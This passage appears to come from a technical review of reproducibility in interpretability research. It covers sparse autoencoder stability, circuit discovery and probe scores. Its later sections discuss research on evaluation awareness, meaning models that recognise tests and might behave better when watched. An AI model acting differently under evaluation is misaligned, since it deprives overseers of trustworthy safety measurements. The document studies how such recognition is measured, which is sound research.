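To show that the proposed mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE has many nearly equivalent ways to represent twenty directions in two dimensions. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises in the same way.

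More training only partly solves the problem. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Switching from a TopK to a ReLU SAE nearly eliminated unstable features but made the reconstruction worse. With a similar number of active features, the ReLU SAE captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. A ReLU SAE needed 91 active features per token to match the reconstruction of a TopK SAE with 32, but only 0.6% of its features were unstable, compared with 5.3% for TopK.

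Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This gave a more stable SAE with nearly the original reconstruction quality, but the method requires training several SAEs first. Some of the selected features became less stable during this brief training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

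Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder will learn similar features when retrained with a different seed. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting feature stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss.

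### How far the scores of explanations can be trusted

Some of the evidence about stable and unstable features depends on explanations that a language model wrote and another model call scored, and these scores vary too. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features reappeared across seeds, but many still got high detection scores. A plausible explanation therefore does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

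van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores depend on choices in the scoring pipeline. They worked with SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active features per experiment. Besides detection and fuzzing, they tested simulation, in which a model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and purity, which measures how far the strongest activations are confined to the concept in the explanation. They then changed one choice at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation.

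For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Within-feature variance is how much a feature's score moves when the pipeline changes. An ICC near 1 means the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between features, while an ICC near 0 means they mostly reflect changes in the pipeline. An estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

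| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation changes the scores little, except in fuzzing. Drawing new examples from the same collection changes them a great deal, although the feature is the same. With a new draw, the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random lists would, which is 0.4 features on average for lists of ten from 250. A low ICC across collections is harder to interpret, because a feature may really be specific to, say, program code. But the top ten also did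 not match between the Pile and C4, two general collections where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

van der Ben and colleagues also split the total variation in scores into variance components. The four pipeline choices together outweighed the type of SAE for every score on both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. They conclude that differences between papers may reflect the pipelines rather than the SAEs.

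That conclusion is stronger for some choices than for others. A comparison between two types of SAE normally uses the average score over many features, and averaging over 250 features reduces independent noise from the draw by a factor of about 16. But changing the collection of texts can shift the average itself. Mean simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections, and scoring more features would not remove that gap. Averages from two papers are therefore safer to compare when both papers use the same texts, but a single feature's score is still weak evidence.

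The finding that features shared across seeds have better explanations on average compares large groups, so noise in individual scores is unlikely to have produced it. The 0.865 for the Supreme Court feature, by contrast, is a single score, picked because it was high, and might well be lower with other passages. Paulo and Belrose tested each explanation on 200 passages, which should reduce this noise, but they did not report how much the scores vary between sets of passages.

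## How much a circuit depends on the prompts and settings used to find it

Most methods for finding circuits don't train any components of their own, so rerunning one with the same prompts and settings normally gives the same circuit. Changing the prompts or settings can give a different circuit, even with the same model weights.

### From edge effects to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one node's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, which many circuit studies use, has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 edges. A typical search uses activation patching to measure each edge's effect on every pair of prompts, averages the effects over the pairs, and keeps the edges whose average is above a cut-off.

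The search keeps an edge only if its average score is above the cut-off, so a small change in that average can change the circuit. Suppose the subject-tracking team sets the cut-off at 0.050, and seven edges score far above it while three score close to it. If the team runs the search on 100 sentence pairs and then on another 100 of the same kind, those three edges could be above the cut-off in one run and below it in the other.

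| Edge | Average over first 100 pairs | Average over second 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.054 (kept) | 0.049 (dropped) |
| B | 0.051 (kept) | 0.052 (kept) |
| C | 0.047 (dropped) | 0.051 (kept) |

No average moved by more than 0.005, but edge C has replaced edge A in the circuit. The two circuits have nine edges each and share eight, so the Jaccard index is 0.8 (eight shared edges out of ten distinct ones). Shifts of this size in the averages are ordinary. If an edge's effect has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.025 across sentence pairs, the standard error with 100 pairs is 0.0025, and the averages from two samples will typically differ by about 0.0035.

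The search that Wu and colleagues use removes any edge left without a connection into or out of it, so losing A could also remove other edges whose own averages did not change.

### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues measured this instability in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model from Meta) and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used three standard tasks:

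- Indirect object identification (IOI). "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".
- Subject-verb agreement.
- Greater-than. Given the year in which something began, the model should complete a later year for its end.

They first calculated exact edge effects for GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than. This takes about 65 million model runs for 1,000 prompts, so they did not repeat it for the other models. An edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's standard deviations were generally smaller than the exact ones, but its means were smaller by a larger proportion.

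An edge's average can be reliable even when its values vary widely across prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. The spread makes an edge's inclusion uncertain when its average lies that close to the cut-off, so the effect on the circuit depends on how many such edges there are.

Méloux and colleagues reran the whole circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples, fresh datasets from the same kind of generator, and paraphrased prompts. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages estimates from several points between the two prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

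| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
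| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

On the five combinations that have all three values, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But fresh data also contain sampling noise, so it is odd that they give much more stable circuits than bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them, which adds some noise. The conditions probably also differ in some other way, because Llama's IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap condition, compared with 15% for fresh data.

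This disagreement rate, which Méloux and colleagues call circuit error, limits what many of the other values can show. Llama's agreement circuits had an error of about 75 to 80% in every condition, and instability among circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is little evidence of whether working circuits vary. The most informative bootstrap result is for GPT-2 small on IOI, where the circuits had an error of only 11% and an average overlap of 0.67. GPT-2 small had perfect overlap on agreement, but this is less impressive because that circuit consists of a single edge. No other combination of model and task reached an overlap of 0.8 under bootstrap, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

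### Circuits from different settings

Changing the settings on fixed data could have an even larger effect. For Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of estimator, averaging method and replacement activation, and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges, so they shared one edge. On greater-than, a ten-edge circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with a 28-edge median circuit, which means they shared three.

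Two circuits can also have a low Jaccard index because they differ in size. For the original Llama model on IOI, one setting produced a circuit of 448 edges, whose Jaccard index with the seven-edge median circuit was only 0.016. At those sizes, this index implies that the larger circuit contained all seven edges of the smaller one, so the two differed only in how much more of the model to include. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger would distinguish this case from the IOI example with one common edge.

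In a broader test on GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once for the greater-than task produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The settings therefore affected which edges were selected, but the selected edges all came from a small part of the model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally, and that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

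Some settings change what an experiment measures as well as the circuit it finds. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues created the second prompt of each pair by adding random noise to the first one's token embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. Overlap between circuits changed with the strength of the noise and was most variable at around 0.2, on a scale from 0.01 to 5. Different components may respond to slight and severe disturbances, in which case circuits found at two noise strengths can differ without either being wrong.

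### Why instability does not rule out a unique circuit

Suppose the true averages of the team's three edges, over all possible sentence pairs, are 0.053, 0.052 and 0.048. Only A and B belong in the circuit, and a large enough sample would show this every time, even though samples of 100 give different circuits. The team's definition therefore gives a single circuit, and the differences between samples are estimation error.

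Stable results don't prove that the circuit is the only one either. If a model had two complete routes to the answer and the search always selected the one with the slightly higher score, every sample would yield the same route. The team would need a different kind of search to find the other.

A better estimator reduces the instability, which suggests that some of it comes from estimation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path between two prompts, where the gradient is the rate at which the output responds to that activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first half and 5 in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × 3 = 3, but the effect through this activation is only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, because most of the change happened while the gradient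 was low.

Wu and colleagues propose a method, CEAP, that does the second calculation. They prove that when the output is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a higher score to the branch whose patching changes the output more. EAP-IG does not guarantee this. They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, for three tasks and four models, and searched for circuits separately for each template. On the same models and prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped across the four sets at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

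*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls the assumption that a model implements each function in a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism the functional anisotropy hypothesis. Its direct evidence against this assumption is a pair of subgraphs that each answer every IOI prompt correctly, yet have a Jaccard index of only 4.1%. The pair is strong evidence that correct answers and a small circuit aren't enough to identify a mechanism, although it doesn't show whether the intact model uses both subgraphs.

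Méloux and colleagues argue that the idea of one correct circuit is often ill-defined. They say the instability they measured is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. Apart from the exact effects on GPT-2 small, their evidence comes from the EAP family of estimators. They expect similar problems with other methods, which also have to average over a finite sample and select edges, but they haven't measured them. They also note that their three tasks follow fairly simple rules and that results might differ on open-ended tasks.

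### Templates that activate separate circuits

More prompts and better estimators won't remove variation if the model handles different sentences in different ways. To test for this, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them. In GPT-2 small, the agreement prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The researchers also found differences between templates on the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

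This seems to conflict with the overlap of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found between paraphrases. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, where the two groups are clearest, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the averages can look alike even when each template has its own circuit.

Wu and colleagues argue that one circuit that explains and controls a task may therefore be hard to find, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tried models trained to be sparse, hoping that more compact circuits would serve every template, but found no strong evidence that this helped. In the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, they call a comprehensive task circuit impossible. That claim is stronger than low overlap can justify, because circuits that share few edges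 might still do the same job.

### When analysts would report different mechanisms

People who rely on a circuit usually want a conclusion about the model rather than a list of edges. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model if they used the same tool with different defensible settings. The question comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic.

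Mahale studied GPT-2 small on IOI and varied seven choices, all taken from published implementations:

- the discovery objective,
- the activations that replace removed edges,
- the way of corrupting the prompts,
- the metric for evaluating circuits,
- the threshold that determines circuit size,
- the wording of the prompts,
- the random sample of prompts.

One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. A fixed program classified each circuit by where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

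Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that passed the threshold rule, and 52% of these used the same evaluation metric, out of four. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to a sparse circuit in late layers.

These two statements could both be true, although Mahale considers them contradictory. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one that lies mostly in early layers. Differences in size also account for some of the reported lack of overlap (the median Jaccard index was 4%). A circuit with 10 edges can't have a Jaccard index above 0.1% with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up 18% of the total.

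When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of conflicting statements fell from 73.2% to 27.5%, and to 27.1% when the statements also left out size. The 27.1% figure is more convincing because it means that analysts with equally large circuits would still disagree about which layers are responsible in more than a quarter of cases.

The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and turned them into statements in the same way. At fixed size, discovered circuits were clearly more stable than random ones, which conflicted 42.3% of the time. Across all sizes, random circuits conflicted less often than discovered ones, at 67.7%. Random sets of 1,000 or more edges lower that overall rate because they touch all 156 heads and MLPs and always lead to the same statement.

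Agreeing on a single setting would help only a little. Using the same evaluation metric lowered the conflict rate from 73.2% to 59.4%, but no other single choice lowered it by more than about three percentage points. Using the same random sample of prompts changed it by less than 0.1 points. That small effect is consistent with the bootstrap results, because many of a circuit's edges can change without the circuit moving from early to late layers.

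The study covers one model, one task and one software library. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but has not yet done so, and says the conclusion is untested at larger scale.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to treating structural differences between circuits as evidence of different mechanisms in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a control mix weighted by natural frequency.

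The researchers used ACDC, which tests edges one at a time by replacing each edge's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes the edge. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using five word conditions and three independently drawn datasets for each.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In four of the five models, rare words gave larger circuits than common ones. A researcher could easily take this as evidence that models have special mechanisms for rare words.

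To test that idea, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one condition. If the added edges were specialized for a particular band, they should raise accuracy much more on that band than on others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
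| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In Pythia-1.4B, edges found for only one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. The same number of random edges added one point. The edges that seemed specific to one band therefore matter for all of them.

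In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions also recovered at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit. Only 1 to 2% of edges specific to one band appeared in all three of that band's datasets. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable connections and that small differences in the prompts determine which ones ACDC keeps. They call the misleading pattern "phantom specialization".

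To check that the test doesn't always find circuits interchangeable, the team trained ten small transformers on two rules. One opening token called for copying an answer from the prompt, and another called for recalling a memorised answer. In six models, separate tests confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

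The team repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using singular and plural nouns from different frequency bands. The added edges again helped other bands almost as much as their own, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.99. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically reliable advantage on the edges' own band, of 1.9 percentage points. Rare nouns did not consistently give larger circuits this time, so that part of the first result may be specific to copying.

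These tests are informative only if researchers keep exactly the edges they selected. Many studies use a looser test that keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any one of them. For the edges common to all conditions, this looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. It can therefore make an incomplete circuit appear to reproduce the behaviour, and it hides differences between circuits.

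Studies that compare whole heads may therefore find more sharing than studies that compare edges. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for IOI and another task in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads. But a shared head may carry different information for different prompts, so such overlap doesn't establish a shared mechanism, just as low overlap doesn't establish separate ones.

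Mahale checked whether the indirect object identification (IOI) circuits got the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, meaning they agreed barely more often than expected by chance given their accuracies. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Agreement on individual prompts is weak evidence for a common mechanism in Makou and colleagues' study too. They report agreement of 78 to 93% in their four larger models, but their circuits are right 88 to 96% of the time on average, and circuits with unrelated errors at those accuracies would agree on about 79 to 92% of prompts. The accuracy gains on other bands are much better evidence because they don't depend on which prompts a circuit gets wrong.

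Low kappa is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, so they may often have captured too little of the mechanism to compare. The largest were right 95% of the time, but two circuits that captured the same mechanism well could still fail on different borderline prompts, giving a low kappa.

Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But the swaps worked best late in the network, where the activation may already contain the answer. These results show that the model represents its answer in the same form for rare and common words, but provide less evidence about how it computes that answer.

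Changing word frequency is a milder change than using a new sentence pattern, so these results are compatible with different templates having different circuits. The tests could also miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points. ACDC keeps or removes an edge for the whole prompt, so it cannot detect whether two frequency bands use the same edge at different positions.

### Telling many mechanisms from one

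The three explanations for differing circuits make different predictions.

| Test | One circuit, noisy estimates | One mechanism, interchangeable edges | Separate mechanisms for different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search with many more prompts of one kind | Circuits become the same | Circuits may still differ between settings | Circuits become more alike within a kind, but not between kinds |
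| Test a circuit on another kind of prompt | Works about as well | Works about as well | Works clearly worse |
| Disable the edges found for only one kind | Little effect | Similar effect on both kinds | Mainly harms that kind |

For word frequency, the evidence favours one mechanism, with estimation noise and interchangeable edges contributing to the differences. For templates, the low overlap that Wu and colleagues found fits either of the last two columns. The subject-tracking team could distinguish between these two explanations by finding one circuit for "The book on the table" and another for "The book that the teachers bought", then testing each circuit on both patterns.

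A model might also have two complete mechanisms for the same prompts, so that disabling either one alone leaves the behaviour intact but disabling both destroys it. Makou and colleagues say that only an experiment that disables several circuits, separately and together, could show whether this is the case. In their copying task, disabling a single circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. A second complete mechanism outside the circuit is therefore unlikely, though the model may still have alternative routes that share some of the circuit's edges.

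*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits across prompt variants in a grid, where each row is the variant used to find a circuit and each column is the variant used to test it. The diagonal, where the two match, is an essential check, because a circuit that does poorly on its own variant is likely to fail on others too, even if the model handles all of them in the same way. With 5% of the model's edges, every EAP-IG circuit recovered at least 30% of the model's behaviour on its own variant, and the median was 90%. But 17 of 59 circuits from plain EAP recovered less than 30%, and four did no better than a model with every edge disabled.

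## How much a probe score depends on the wording of its prompts

Prompts affect probes as well as circuits. The subject-tracking team has little freedom in labelling its sentences, because grammar determines whether a subject is singular or plural. Researchers probing for a more abstract concept, such as honesty, often write two contrasting sets of prompts. Many wordings would fit the same concept, and the published score doesn't show how much it depends on the wording they chose.

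The clearest evidence comes from work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better whenever it recognised a test, so several groups have looked for signs of this recognition in models' activations.

### Building a probe from two sets of prompts

These groups mostly use a difference-of-means probe, which needs no training. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built one for a Llama model with 70 billion weights:

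1. Write a set of questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and pair each one with two answers, yes and no.
2. At every layer, average the activations at the answer token over all the yes versions, do the same for the no versions, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Scale the difference to length 1, which gives one direction per layer.
4. To score a new text, take the dot product of this direction with the activation at each token, and average over the tokens.

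Write a(x) for the activation on prompt x. The direction v and the score of a new text are

v = mean of a(x) over evaluation prompts − mean of a(x) over deployment prompts

score(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

If each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for evaluation and (1, 2) for deployment, the difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would affect the score.

Researchers judge the direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test item scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nguyen and colleagues used 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment. They tried six sets of contrasting prompts and kept the best of the 80 layers for each. With the same model and items, AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 across the six sets.

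An AUROC of 0.3 separates the two groups as well as 0.7 does, but in the opposite direction. Later studies therefore often report the distance from 0.5 at the best layer, which would be 0.2 in both cases. The direction can change between layers of the same model. In one model examined in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), AUROC was 0.22 at one layer and 0.73 at another.

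### Two studies that disagree about model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They reported that the score rises with model size as a power law, which would allow forecasts for larger models. They left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size and peaked at unusual layers. They linked this to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training.

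Chaudhary and colleagues also tried three chat templates, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's, on a model with 20 billion weights. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two, so they used default templates throughout. The difference was also an early sign that text around the prompt can affect the result.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) objected that most model families in the earlier study had only one or two sizes. He tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. AUROC for Qwen2.5 rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. For Gemma 2, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586.

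Manek's main claim was that the best layer for a probe comes earlier in larger models. In Qwen2.5, it was 97% of the way through the network at 3 billion weights and 2% at 14 billion. The best layer also shifted earlier in Gemma 2. He cautiously suggested that larger models might recognise the context of a prompt sooner.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

In the single-author preprint *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much probe results depend on prompt wording. He wrote six framings that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and put the same task texts inside each. He paired every evaluation framing with every ordinary-use framing, which gave 36 pairs, each with its own direction. He scored every direction on the same 400 items, using four Qwen2.5 models.

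Only the deployment framing changes in the table below. The evaluation framing is always a statement to the model that an oversight team is watching the session. The scores are distances from an AUROC of 0.5, and the last column is their correlation with the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
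| Model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Assistant in a private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size by using the first framing, or that it shrinks by using the third. The third framing shows less of a trend than its correlation suggests, because the smallest model scores high and the other three score almost the same. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

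Correlations over four points can easily change sign by chance. Noël calculates that if every correlation were noise, there would be an 83% probability of all six evaluation framings showing both signs. He gets better evidence by splitting the scoring items in half. The 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other, or 0.87 after the standard correction for using only half the items. The differences between framings are therefore largely reproducible for these four models. But new items can't show whether other models of the same sizes would follow the same slopes, and each size here is a single training run.

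Noël repeated the design on two more model families. The correlations again took both signs, but 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. One framing chosen at random would therefore usually give a trend in the same direction as Chaudhary and colleagues found, with a substantial risk of the opposite result.

Noël has shown that wording can reverse the trend, but not that it explains why the two earlier studies disagree. He concludes that it does because both published correlations lie within the range of his 36, but that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94, so almost any correlation would lie within it. Both studies also built their probes from the 203 question pairs that Nguyen and colleagues had released, so they didn't choose different contrasts. They did study different models, with only the Gemma and Llama families in common and different generations of each.

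His framings may also vary more, or in different ways, than the framings researchers normally use. All three deployment framings in the table tell the model that nobody is grading or checking its work, which few real deployment prompts do.

### How far the directions themselves agree

The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the task texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Noël measured this on ten models from four families, so this result has a broader basis than the size trends.

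Even 0.37 slightly overstates the agreement, because some of the pairs have a framing in common, so their directions are calculated using the same average for that framing. By Noël's estimate, 27% of the variation in directions is common to all pairs, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Two directions with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine of about 0.27. That is still far above the roughly 0.03 typical of random directions in a thousand dimensions, so the framings do share something, although it need not be the concept of evaluation.

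Further training may change a direction very little when the prompt wording is held fixed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the same 16 prompt pairs on several checkpoints of Olmo 3. The directions from all stages after supervised fine-tuning had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosines with the direction from the base model were much lower, at 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

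### Splitting a score into its sources

Noël uses generalizability theory to measure how much of a score is due to the model. Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed the theory for tests of people. Suppose several examiners mark pupils' essays on several topics. A pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner, and on combinations of these, such as how well the pupil knows the topic. Researchers can use the theory to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source.

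In Noël's study, models take the place of pupils, while framings and blocks of items take the place of topics and examiners. The total variance in the scores splits into these components:

| Variance component | What it measures | Effect on a ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Lasting differences between models | The quantity of interest |
| Framing | Framings that raise or lower every model's score | None |
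| Item | Items that raise or lower every model's score | None |
| Framing × item | Items that suit one framing better, for every model | None |
| Model × framing | Differences between models that depend on the framing | Distorts it, less so with more framings |
| Model × item | Differences between models that depend on the items | Distorts it, less so with more items |
| Residual | Everything else | Distorts it, less so with more of either |

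The earlier table of scores contains an example of model × framing interaction. The 7B model scores 0.047 higher than the 0.5B model with the agent framing, but 0.054 lower with the private-chat framing. Averaged over the two framings, the models score nearly the same, at 0.203 and 0.206.

The generalizability coefficient, written Eρ², estimates how reliably a study ranks the models. It is the model variance divided by the model variance plus everything that distorts the ranking. With k framings and n blocks of items,

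Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)]

A coefficient of 1 means that another study with new framings and items should give the same relative scores, and 0 means that the scores contain no dependable difference between models. (A separate coefficient applies when researchers care about a model's absolute score, because a framing that raises every score then matters too. It is never higher than the coefficient for rankings.)

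In the main Qwen2.5 analysis, the model accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. If we set this component to 1, Noël's results imply values of about 46 for model × framing, 3.4 for model × item and 5 for the residual. The formula then gives:

| Framings | Blocks of items | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
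| Unlimited | 4, as in the study | 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) | 0.541 |

Adding items removes the 3.4 and the 5, but removing the 46 requires adding framings, because every new item goes through the same framing. The remaining limit of 0.541 comes from having only four blocks of items, so a study would eventually need more items as well as more framings.

Interaction is worse than ordinary noise because it can look like a stable result. If a study's ranking of models were mostly noise, repeating the study with new items would probably change the order and the researchers would notice, but a ranking that depends on the framing stays the same when the framing is reused. Treating one sampled prompt as the only possible one is a mistake statisticians call the fixed-effect fallacy. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes a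 similar effect in essay marking. Two markers usually agree well on a single topic, partly because holding the topic fixed counts a writer's luck with it as ability.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model, and how much is the instrument?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to studies of what AI models prefer. It divides the interaction component by the sum of the interaction and model components. A result near 1 means the score describes a model paired with an instrument rather than the model alone. The corresponding ratio for Noël's Qwen2.5 models is 46/47, or 0.98.

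The coefficient also falls when the models are nearly alike, so a low value doesn't always mean that the instrument is bad. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.60 for one safety measure on which nearly all models scored close to the maximum, and attributes it to the similar scores rather than to disagreement between raters. Noël's four models may be another such case. Averaged over all framings, their scores differ by at most 0.023, compared with 0.102 for the same models in Manek's study.

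Results from the other two families partly support this reading. The Qwen2.5 coefficient is slightly lower here because Noël recalculated it to make the three comparable.

| Family | Sizes | Model's share of variance | Coefficient with one framing | Model × framing relative to model × item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 times |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 times |
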